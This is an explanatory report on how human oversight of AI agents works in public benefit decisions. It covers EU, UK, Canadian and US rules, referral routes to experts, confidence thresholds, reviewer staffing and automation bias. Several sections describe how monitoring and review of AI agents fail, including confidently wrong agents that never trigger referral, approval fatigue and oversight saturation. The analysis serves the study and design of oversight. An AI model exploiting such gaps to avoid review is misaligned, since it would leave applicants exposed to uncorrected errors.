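The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, here the agency that uses it. Most of the Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI used to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

Article 14 mainly places duties on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to a person who makes the decision. A warning in the manual might meet this duty, but overseers who know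 about the bias may still be influenced by it.

Under Article 26, the agency, as the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it finds a serious risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a large gap, because providers must specify oversight measures but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out complex ones. A strict regulator could answer that those measures belong in the instructions, which deployers must follow. Even then, what deployers had to do would depend largely on how demanding the provider made its instructions.

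Lawmakers first drafted the Act with more conventional systems in mind, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that its idea of control suits agents. A stop button helps only if somebody recognises the problem in time, and some actions leave no safe state to return to. Stopping an agent that has already disclosed a tax record, for example, does not reverse the disclosure. The difficulty is smaller when an agent's drafts wait in a caseworker's queue, because the agency can stop the queue and cause no harm beyond the delay. How well Article 14 works for agents will therefore depend partly on which permissions agencies give them.

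The EU has postponed all of these duties for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding benefit claims, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the delay largely to late technical standards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The operator needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. The first three have rough equivalents in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The last is harder to put into law because it depends on what the organisation rewards. For example, a caseworker with full authority to reject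 a draft may still approve it if rejecting it takes an hour and her manager judges her by how many files she completes.

The EDPS also warns against using oversight to justify deploying a defective system. Reviewers may miss subtle errors, and an agency that expects them to catch everything may test the system less carefully. The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so agencies don't have to follow it.

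### Whether a signature makes the decision human

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If an AI agent refuses someone unemployment benefit without an official taking part, the agency would normally need a law that allows this.

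A token click on "approve" does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to guidance from European data protection regulators. The guidance, which predates today's agents, requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty under Article 22 to do so.

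The ruling concerned a decision-support score that one company passed to another. It probably also applies to a public body that buys scores from a supplier and nearly always follows them. Applying it to a caseworker who approves drafts from the agency's own agent would extend the ruling further, though its reasoning favours doing so. On practical grounds, the EDPS similarly advises agencies to treat a system as if it were acting autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

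"Drawing strongly" is hard to define. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. But a very high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the human is a formality. If an agent is right on 98 claims in 100, a careful expert should accept about 98 of its drafts, and someone who reads nothing will accept all 100. How the expert handled the two wrong drafts is better evidence.

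Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a significant decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and requires decision-makers to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British agency without meaningful human involvement in a decision therefore takes on extra duties, whereas in the EU the decision may be unlawful.

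### Decisions reserved for people

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects are minor or fairly easy to reverse, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. Requirements for training and outside review also rise with the level. The levels make it clear when a person must decide, so compliance depends less on judging how involved an official was. However, an official who approves every draft without reading it would appear to comply.

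An older rule restricts who can decide eligibility for US food aid. As of 2025, federal law still required states to use merit-system staff, who are public employees hired and promoted under civil service standards, to certify households for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. Contractors cannot make that decision in their place. An AI agent may collect documents or calculate income, but a state that let it issue the final decision would have difficulty complying with the law.

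The merit rule was not designed for AI, and a qualified employee can still accept a bad draft. Unlike the other rules, though, the food aid rules require states to regularly review a sample of cases for payment errors. These reviews measure how many mistakes remain after the computer and the staff have done their work, but not how many the staff caught.

| Rule | Who must supervise | Competence and powers | Must anyone show that supervision catches errors? |
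|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Whoever the agency chooses, for high-impact AI | Periodic training and assessment; a fail-safe where practicable | No; agencies test and monitor the AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | People the agency assigns, for high-risk AI | Competence, training, authority and support; can reverse output or stop the system | No; providers must show that the design allows oversight |
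| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone who takes a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Authority and competence to change the decision, under regulators' guidance | No, though the agency may have to show that involvement was real |
| UK Act of 2025 | Someone meaningfully involved, or a person who can intervene on request | Ministers may define meaningful involvement | No |
| Canadian directive | A human final decision-maker at levels III and IV | Training that rises with the impact level | No; departments test and monitor the system |
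| US food aid (as of 2025) | State merit-system employees | Civil service hiring standards; power to decide eligibility | No, but states measure the payment errors that remain |

### Testing the supervisor first

While the AI Act was still a draft, the economist Johannes Walter proposed a compulsory test of human oversight for every high-risk use in *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023). In its simplest form, the test compares the results under oversight with the results without intervention. He argued that the law should not rely on people if they fail to prevent harm or make things worse. In a shorter version for The Parliament Magazine, he called for randomised controlled trials as part of the checks that high-risk systems already need.

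The comparison has to measure two kinds of mistake. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer catches, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. A reviewer could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every output, so that rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is useful.

Walter thought oversight could sometimes work, and cited cases in which officials corrected bad recommendations. He disagreed with the researcher Ben Green, whose 2022 survey of oversight policies found that people mostly cannot do what those policies require. Walter's claim that the draft Act ignored human error was too strong, since the draft already mentioned automation bias. But lawmakers did not adopt his test, and the final Act does not require anyone to run trials of the people who oversee a system.

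His evidence came from systems that gave recommendations, and his method is easier to apply to some uses of agents than to others. If a caseworker approves an agent's drafts, the agency has both the draft and the final version on file and can ask an independent panel which was right. The comparison is harder when the agent has also written to the applicant while handling the case. Stopping an unnecessary letter can change the rest of the case, and the agency has no record of what would have happened if the letter had been sent. To make the comparison, it would have to run simulated cases or randomly assign some real cases to a different form of supervision.

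The main objection to testing the overseers is cost. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight is already expensive and can cancel out the benefit of using an agent, and testing would add to the expense. If an agent is wrong on 2 claims in 100, experts would have to decide about 5,000 claims again to find 100 natural errors. At 20 minutes per claim, that takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Even then, if reviewers had caught half of the errors, the estimate of the share they catch would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A major update to the agent could also make the result out of date.

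Planting known errors among ordinary drafts takes much less work. Preparing 100 of them might take a few weeks, and reviewers would check them as part of their normal work. But experts can only plant mistakes they have thought of, so the test provides little evidence about edge cases nobody foresaw. The agency would also need to remove every planted error before it reached an applicant.

The cost of a full trial is a good reason not to demand one for every small office tool. It is a much weaker reason for an agent that handles thousands of benefit claims, because the agency already pays people to review the agent's work and tells the public that their review is a safeguard.

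## How do hard cases reach an expert, and how many can one expert handle?

An agency that lets an agent finish most claims alone needs a way to pick out the ones an expert should see. There are six common ways to do this, and each misses some edge cases. The hardest to catch is the confident error, a wrong answer that the agent rates as very likely right, because nothing in the agent's output gives a reason to refer it. The number of experts also limits how many cases an agency can refer. Referring even one case in twenty can occupy a whole team, and major US federal agencies lost more than a tenth of their staff in 2025.

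### Six routes to an expert

The simplest method is a fixed rule, in which the agency lists features that always send a claim to a person, such as a gap in earnings of more than three months. Officials can read the list, and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it. But a rule covers only the situations that the people who wrote it thought of, and it works only if the agent gets the facts right. If the agent misreads the warehouse worker's earnings record and finds no gap, the rule won't send her claim to a person.

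Many designs instead refer a case to an expert when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *LoMASA* (2026) describes this approach in an AI system that prepares sales quotes. The designers use the probability that the language model assigns to each possible answer, and set a threshold that should keep errors below a target rate. Cases that neither a fast model nor a slower one can settle go to a human. The designers chose these probabilities over asking the model how sure it is, because the confidence that models state tends to be too high. Whatever measure an agency uses, this method misses cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

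Software can also compare each new file with past ones and refer those that differ most to an expert. That should catch a claim in a format nobody has submitted before, or from a kind of employer that was missing from the test data. It misses claims that look ordinary apart from one decisive fact, such as a date in a hospital letter. It also refers many harmless files, such as those with an odd layout or a foreign address, which take up experts' time.

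An agency can require an expert's approval before particular actions, such as refusing a claim, stopping a payment or sending a record to another organisation. The expert sees these cases even if the agent detects no problem, so the rule suits actions that can't be reversed. But it misses errors in actions the agency didn't consider serious enough to require approval. In Medicare's WISeR trial, for example, clinicians check proposed refusals, so they may never see a wrong approval. Even a minor error, such as an unnecessary request for documents, can affect 5,000 people if the agent repeats it. The rule also misses actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as telling an applicant about a second benefit.

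The person affected may ask for a human. She often knows something that isn't in the file, and no other route brings in that knowledge. But an applicant who doesn't notice the agent's mistake has no reason to ask, and someone who was overpaid may stay quiet to keep the money. Requests also tend to come after the decision, when the applicant may already have missed a payment.

Random sampling is the only route that doesn't require a person or a program to suspect a problem. Experts check a random share of the cases the agent didn't refer to them, and use the results to estimate how often the agent is wrong. But a small sample often misses rare cases. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a week, ten of them involve the same unforeseen circumstance, and the agent gets all ten wrong. A 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten in a given week. On average, the first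 would turn up after about ten weeks, when the agent would have decided about 100 of these claims wrongly.

### Errors the agent is confident about

If only accuracy matters, the ideal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) is to refer a case to a person whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right. An expert can often do better by finding information that isn't in the file, for instance by phoning the hospital.

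*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should refer a case to a human when the agent's probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of the referral and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs $20 and an error loses $3,000, the agent should refer any case where it is less than 99.3% likely to be right. This assumes that the human is always right and that the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, which means that answers it rates at 90% are right nine times in ten.

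DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight language models pass a case to a human. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or readers judged an online comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose either to act on it or to pass the case on. In most runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate predictions were for cases of that kind, so they could separate the model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy.

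The models differed widely in how readily they referred cases. GPT-5-nano referred half its cases when it learned that its accuracy was about 91%, while GPT-5-mini did so only at about 53%. Larger models were not consistently more or less likely to refer. An agency that switched from one of these models to the other could see its referrals multiply or nearly disappear, even if its instructions stayed the same.

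Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. Without information about accuracy, they acted as if they were more accurate than they really were in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. An agency that checks confidence only across its whole caseload could therefore miss a group of claims in which the agent is badly overconfident.

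The researchers trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the expected costs step by step. When given a figure for its own accuracy, it then made almost every referral decision correctly, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made up its own and its score fell to about 84%. Training had taught it to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. An agency could supply such figures from audits of past cases, although a new edge case by definition has few precedents.

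These were one-step predictions by models that are mostly smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a benefits agent. The variation between models is a good reason to measure each one before use and again after an update. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a weaker model that hands work to a stronger one. It proves a limit on the extra loss from bad handovers, which depends on the quality of the weaker model's confidence estimates. Shaikh identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main cause of failure. The same problem arises when the work goes to a human expert, who can't correct an error if the agent was too confident to hand over the case.

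A model may also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every try and every variant.

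In a benefits office, this kind of inconsistency could mean that two applicants in the same position get different decisions because they worded their letters differently. An agency that tests its agent only once on each sample claim may not notice, so it would do better to run each one several times with small changes in wording. It could do the same with live claims and send an expert the ones that get different answers. This would take more computing, but it would catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses. If the agent makes the same mistake on every run, though, the answers will agree and the claim won't be referred.

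The 85.8% figure is probably too pessimistic for written claims. Kelly and colleagues built their groups from questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters for scanned letters but much less for typed text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models had improved significantly over the previous six months. But each question took a single exchange, while an agent's case takes many steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole case right only 82% of the time.

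### When a review is worth its cost

However a case reaches an expert, reviewing it may cost more than the losses it prevents. Let e be the agent's error rate, L the average loss when an error goes through, and d the detection rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss per case is e·L. Review prevents e·d·L of that loss.

The reviewer also does some harm. A share 1 − e of the agent's outputs are correct, and the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of those, which is the false-override rate. If each wrong change costs M, the expected harm per case is (1 − e)·f·M. Review pays if the loss it prevents, minus the harm it does, is more than its cost, c:

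e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M > c

For example, suppose an agent gets 2% of claims wrong and each error costs $3,000. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each claim, so a review costs $20. The reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, at $500 each. If the reviewer catches 60% of the agent's errors, review prevents $36.00 of loss per claim and causes $4.90. The net benefit is $31.10, which is more than the $20 cost. If the reviewer catches only 30%, review prevents $18.00 of loss and the net benefit falls to $13.10, so the agency loses $6.90 on every review. The agency breaks even if the reviewer catches 41.5% of errors.

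These inputs are invented, but the example shows that the value of review depends heavily on the detection rate. Researchers have measured this rate in controlled studies, but agencies rarely publish theirs. The agent's accuracy matters just as much. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, reviewing every claim is no longer worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.4%. As agents improve, reviewing every claim becomes harder to justify, and choosing the right cases to review becomes more important.

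Good referral makes each review more valuable because the referred claims are more likely to contain errors. If the agent refers 500 of its 10,000 weekly claims and would have been wrong on 10% of those, each review is worth $175.50, nearly nine times its cost. But at an overall error rate of 2%, the agent makes 200 errors a week, and only 50 of them are among the referred claims. The other 150 are in claims that the agent kept. Experts who catch 60% of the 50 find 30, which is 15% of all the agent's errors, even though a test of the reviewers alone would show a 60% catch rate.

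Under the formula, the confidence below which an agent should refer a case also falls, from 99.3% to about 98.6% with this imperfect reviewer. To apply either threshold, the agent would have to distinguish a 98% chance of being right from a 99% chance, but the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were sometimes wrong about their accuracy by tens of percentage points. An agency would be unwise to rely on a confidence threshold alone when errors are expensive.

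This calculation is a poor way to protect rights. L is an average, but losing $3,000 in benefits may inconvenience one applicant and cause another to lose her home. The applicant bears that loss while the agency pays for the review, so an agency that counted only its own budget would treat a wrongful refusal as money saved and conclude that checking refusals is never worth the money. Even if it counted everyone's losses, it would send experts to large claims before small ones, which would give less protection to people whose claims are small because they earned little.

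If the law entitles someone to reasons, a hearing or a human decision, the agency must provide them whatever the review costs. The formula is more useful for choices the law leaves open, such as whether experts should spend ten extra hours reviewing refusals or a random sample.

### How many reviewers an office needs

An agency that knows its referral rate can estimate how many experts it needs. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases a week, each referral takes 20 minutes, and each reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviewing. One reviewer could then handle 90 referrals a week, or 0.9% of the office's cases.

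| Share of cases referred | Referrals a week | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 167 | 6 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 500 | 17 |
| 28% | 2,800 | 933 | 32 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 112 |

The 28% is the share of prescription renewals that Doctronic's system referred to physicians in Utah. A prescription probably takes less time to check than a benefit claim. The last row shows what it would take to approve every output.

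Six reviewers have 180 hours for 167 hours of work, which leaves little slack. If one of them is ill for a week, the other five can handle 450 referrals and 50 have to wait. Twenty minutes per referral may also be too short, since the agent is supposed to refer the difficult cases. At 40 minutes each, the same 500 referrals would need twelve reviewers.

An overloaded office can let the queue grow, hurry each review or set the agent to refer fewer cases. Only the first makes waiting times longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce work faster than people can examine it. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

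Setting an agent to refer fewer cases is sometimes reasonable. The physicians in Utah thought about 9 of the 28 referrals per 100 requests were too cautious. Without those, the office in the table would need 22 reviewers instead of 32. But an agency needs to know which referrals are unnecessary before it drops them, and a staff shortage isn't evidence that any are.

### Watching several agents at once

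Experts who watch agents live need a different estimate, because their work doesn't arrive as separate files. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the job becomes deciding which agents deserve attention.

Research on robots offers a rough method. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. They estimated it by dividing a robot's activity time, which is how long it works effectively before it needs attention, by the interaction time, which is how long the person takes to deal with it.

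*FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, found that each drone needed a person about once every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control about 38, but around half of the interactions were launches after charging, which took only about 5. The average interaction therefore took roughly 25 seconds, so one person could handle about ten drones.

Other studies with robots found similar or lower numbers. Olsen and Wood found little further benefit from adding more than about eight simulated robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), and they thought the limit depended heavily on the task. Operators in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder, partly because there were many more interactions between the drones.

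An agency could apply the same calculation to agents. If an agent works on claims for an average of 15 minutes before a supervisor has to look at something, and looking takes three minutes, one supervisor could watch five agents. Five is probably the maximum, because the calculation uses averages. Sometimes two agents will need attention at once, and one will have to wait or carry on alone. Switching between unrelated files also takes time. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that their new model is more accurate than the commonly used ones, which rely on how long a person can leave a robot alone.

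For casework, the bigger weakness is that fan-out covers only problems that somebody notices. A drone about to hit something sets off a collision warning, but an agent that misreads a hospital letter goes on working normally, so it seems to need no attention. To find such errors, a supervisor would need to read the files, and the interaction time would be closer to the 20 minutes of a full review. With 15 minutes of activity between checks, one supervisor could not keep up with even one agent.

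Supervisors also need time to act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on remote and multi-vehicle supervision. In that research, the time available was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well a person took over, and it often mattered more than experience. People who mainly monitor a system detect failures later and have to work out what is happening before they can intervene. An office agent can look up a record and send a letter in seconds, so an agency that wants to supervise such actions live has to make the agent pause first.

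### Fewer people to do the reviewing

Some US officials now argue that the government no longer has the staff to keep a human in the loop. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called it "untenable" at a conference on October 21, 2026, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wants agents to do the work and then report back. But he would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had isolated the agents behind a protected zone.

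Ankur Saini of the Transportation Department had made a related argument in May. He wants agents to request documents from trucking companies without a person in the loop, and FedScoop quotes him as saying that otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". Rojas complained that his department had lost staff, but Saini's point about speed would hold even in a fully staffed agency, because a person takes minutes to do what an agent does in seconds.

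Other officials disagree. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, saying that whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. The officials from Medicare's agency and the Energy Department who spoke in May also wanted to keep people involved. Officials from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement have so far hesitated to adopt agents.

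Rojas is right that agencies have fewer people. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), about 378,000 employees left 22 major agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. The agencies' total workforce fell by 11.3%.

| Agency | Left in 2025 | Hired in 2025 | Change in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 26,160 | 6,203 | −17.7% |
| Health and Human Services | 21,438 | 2,884 | −19.6% |
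| Social Security Administration | 8,146 | 91 | −13.7% |
| Transportation | 8,812 | 4,097 | −7.6% |
| Treasury | 31,180 | 3,939 | −26.1% |
| Veterans Affairs | 56,148 | 28,732 | −7.3% |

IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* gives an earlier count of 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires from Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. GAO's figures run to January 2026 and include temporary employees and transfers between agencies, which probably explains much of the difference. Both counts give a net loss of about 250,000. The workforce hasn't recovered since, as OPM's *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss since January 20, 2025 at 258,108, in data up to September 2026.

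These counts don't show how many of the people who left could have judged an agent's work. But 83% of the departures GAO counted were resignations or retirements, so agencies had limited control over which expertise they lost. The Social Security Administration, which decides some of the most complicated benefit claims in the country, hired about one person for every 90 who left.

An office with six reviewers that shrank at Agriculture's rate would lose about one. The remaining five could handle 450 of the 500 weekly referrals, so after ten weeks the backlog would equal a full week's referrals. That is a real problem, but a much smaller one than having to approve every output, which would take 112 people at 20 minutes a case, compared with six people for a 5% referral rate. Rojas's word "untenable" fits approval of every output much better than it fits referral. An agency that saves work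 by using an agent could also assign some of the freed staff to the cases the agent refers.

The safeguards Rojas describes, minimal privileges and isolated networks, limit the damage from an agent that breaks into something or falls under an attacker's control. They don't catch a wrong decision the agent makes using only the records and tools it is supposed to use, such as refusing a valid benefit claim. His conditions make more sense for network security, which is his field.

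Auditors have found shortages of technical expertise too. When GAO examined how five agencies buy AI, officials at all five reported limited access to "subject matter experts", by which GAO mainly meant people such as data scientists and software engineers, not the benefits or medical experts who would review cases. But the two shortages are connected. Officials working on Veterans Affairs' Automated Decision Support, which is meant to speed up benefits, said they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. An agency like this may not think to ask how an AI agent decides which cases to refer, or be able to check the answer.

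Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports from another GAO audit that the Defense Department's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. GAO also surveyed ten officials building AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office's staff write guidance and don't review individual outputs, but without such staff a project can more easily go into use before anyone has arranged the monitoring.

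### What a handoff needs

Even a well-staffed team can't help if cases reach it too late or without the information it needs. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox". Agents are valuable because people don't have to watch every step, but the less people watch, the more they depend on the software around the agent to limit what it can do, record its actions and stop it at the right moment. The agent's work still has to be checked, and some of the checking may fall to people who learn of an error too late to prevent it.

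Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other documents about agents to see how much of this software is visible to the public. They found a clear description of the tools an agent could use in 40 documents and a clear record of its actions in 37. They found a clear explanation of how an agent passes work to someone else in only 7, a check before a consequential action in 6, and a checker that was clearly independent of the agent in 4. The study can't show how common such controls are, since developers may not describe all the ones they have. The sample was also not representative, and one person did most of the coding. But an agency that chose an agent from public documents would learn far more about what the agent can do than about how to stop it.

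Judging by their account, a handoff must come before the action takes effect, give the expert evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reports, and stop the action until the expert decides.

In the warehouse worker's case, the first condition means the expert sees the claim before the agent sends a refusal or orders a payment. Some steps need a check before then, such as sending her former employer a letter that mentions the hospital stay.

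For the second condition, the expert needs the hospital letter and the earnings record themselves, because a summary by the agent would repeat any misreading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that the human must be able to inspect the loop independently, and cites evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before making their own. An agency could therefore show the expert the documents first and the agent's draft afterwards. It shouldn't rely on the expert's sense of whether they have checked enough, since the 36 people who oversaw agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task, even though how often they found the defects varied a lot.

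The third condition requires both legal authority and suitable software. An expert who isn't allowed to change the outcome can't help the applicant, as with the Dutch drivers whose speed sign was missing. The agency also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a referral. If the agent goes ahead after two days without a reply, the expert can't stop it in time when the queue is longer than two days. If the claim waits, the applicant goes without money, so the agency might pay a provisional amount until an expert reaches her file.

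## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes in controlled studies?

An expert can approve a wrong draft even when the case arrives in time and with the original documents attached. To study how often this happens, researchers show people a system's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and record what people do. Reviewers catch some errors but miss many others, and reject many correct answers. Almost all of the experiments used a single suggestion or score, so the results apply more to an expert who approves an agent's drafts than to one who watches an agent at work.

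### How a review goes wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as when a caseworker signs the refusal that the agent drafted for the warehouse worker. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the agent doesn't mention that a hospital stay can excuse a gap in contributions, and the caseworker doesn't think of it either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains the distinction, but its experiment could measure only commission. An agent that handles a whole case has many more chances to leave something out than a system that only produces a score, so omission probably matters more for agents than it did for older systems.

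Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who reads "refuse" before opening the file may look mainly for reasons to refuse. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided which legal provision a piece of illegal online content fell under. When the AI was wrong, people given an "evaluative" format, designed to help them weigh the options, chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people given a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. The two formats differ in more than the order in which they present information, so anchoring may account for only part of the gap.

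Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. If an agent is right on 98 claims in 100 and a caseworker reviews three an hour, she will see an error about once every two working days. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly argues that keeping reviewers motivated costs organisations more as the AI's error rate falls.

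Watching a system live has the same weakness. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it. It signaled the operator to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

Reviewers who get too many requests can start approving them reflexively, whether or not errors are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this "approval fatigue".

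Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct outputs, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes this as the opposite of automation bias, and reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. But the same group of reviewers can accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

### Skill and willingness to override

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5%, she catches 12 of the errors but also changes 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Only 12 of her 61 overrides are right, or about one in five. If every wrong override turns a correct decision into an incorrect one, her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 57.

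This happens because a small percentage of the 980 correct outputs is more than a large percentage of the 20 wrong ones. At the same detection rate, her review would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if she overrode less than about 1.2% of the correct outputs.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reviewer's skill from her willingness to override. Each output makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Skill is how far apart the two averages are. Willingness is how little suspicion the reviewer needs before she overrides. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, skill is

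d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 outputs if she becomes more or less willing to override, and what a more skilled reviewer would do.

| Reviewer | Skill (d′) | Detection rate | False-override rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
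|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 1.9 | 33% | 1% | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| The reviewer above | 1.9 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| Eager to override | 1.9 | 80% | 14.5% | 16 | 142 | 146 |
| Reluctant but more skilled | 3.0 | 75% | 1% | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Telling staff to be more critical may only make them more eager to overrule the agent. Their detection rate would rise from 60% to 80%, but the number of wrong decisions would more than double. Only the more skilled reviewer leaves fewer wrong decisions than the agent made.

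The table counts every wrong decision equally, which is often unfair to the eager reviewer. If a missed error means someone loses her home and a wrong override means an extra phone call, making 142 extra calls to catch 16 errors may be reasonable.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

A randomised trial from 2025 is probably the closest experiment to benefits work. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food aid. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The researchers based the questions on common errors in real cases and had professional auditors check the answers. For 94 caseworkers, every question came with a suggestion from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. The other 31 answered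 without suggestions and got 49% right.

The suggestions helped on average. Chatbots that were right only 53% to 73% of the time still raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, and chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time raised it by 27 points.

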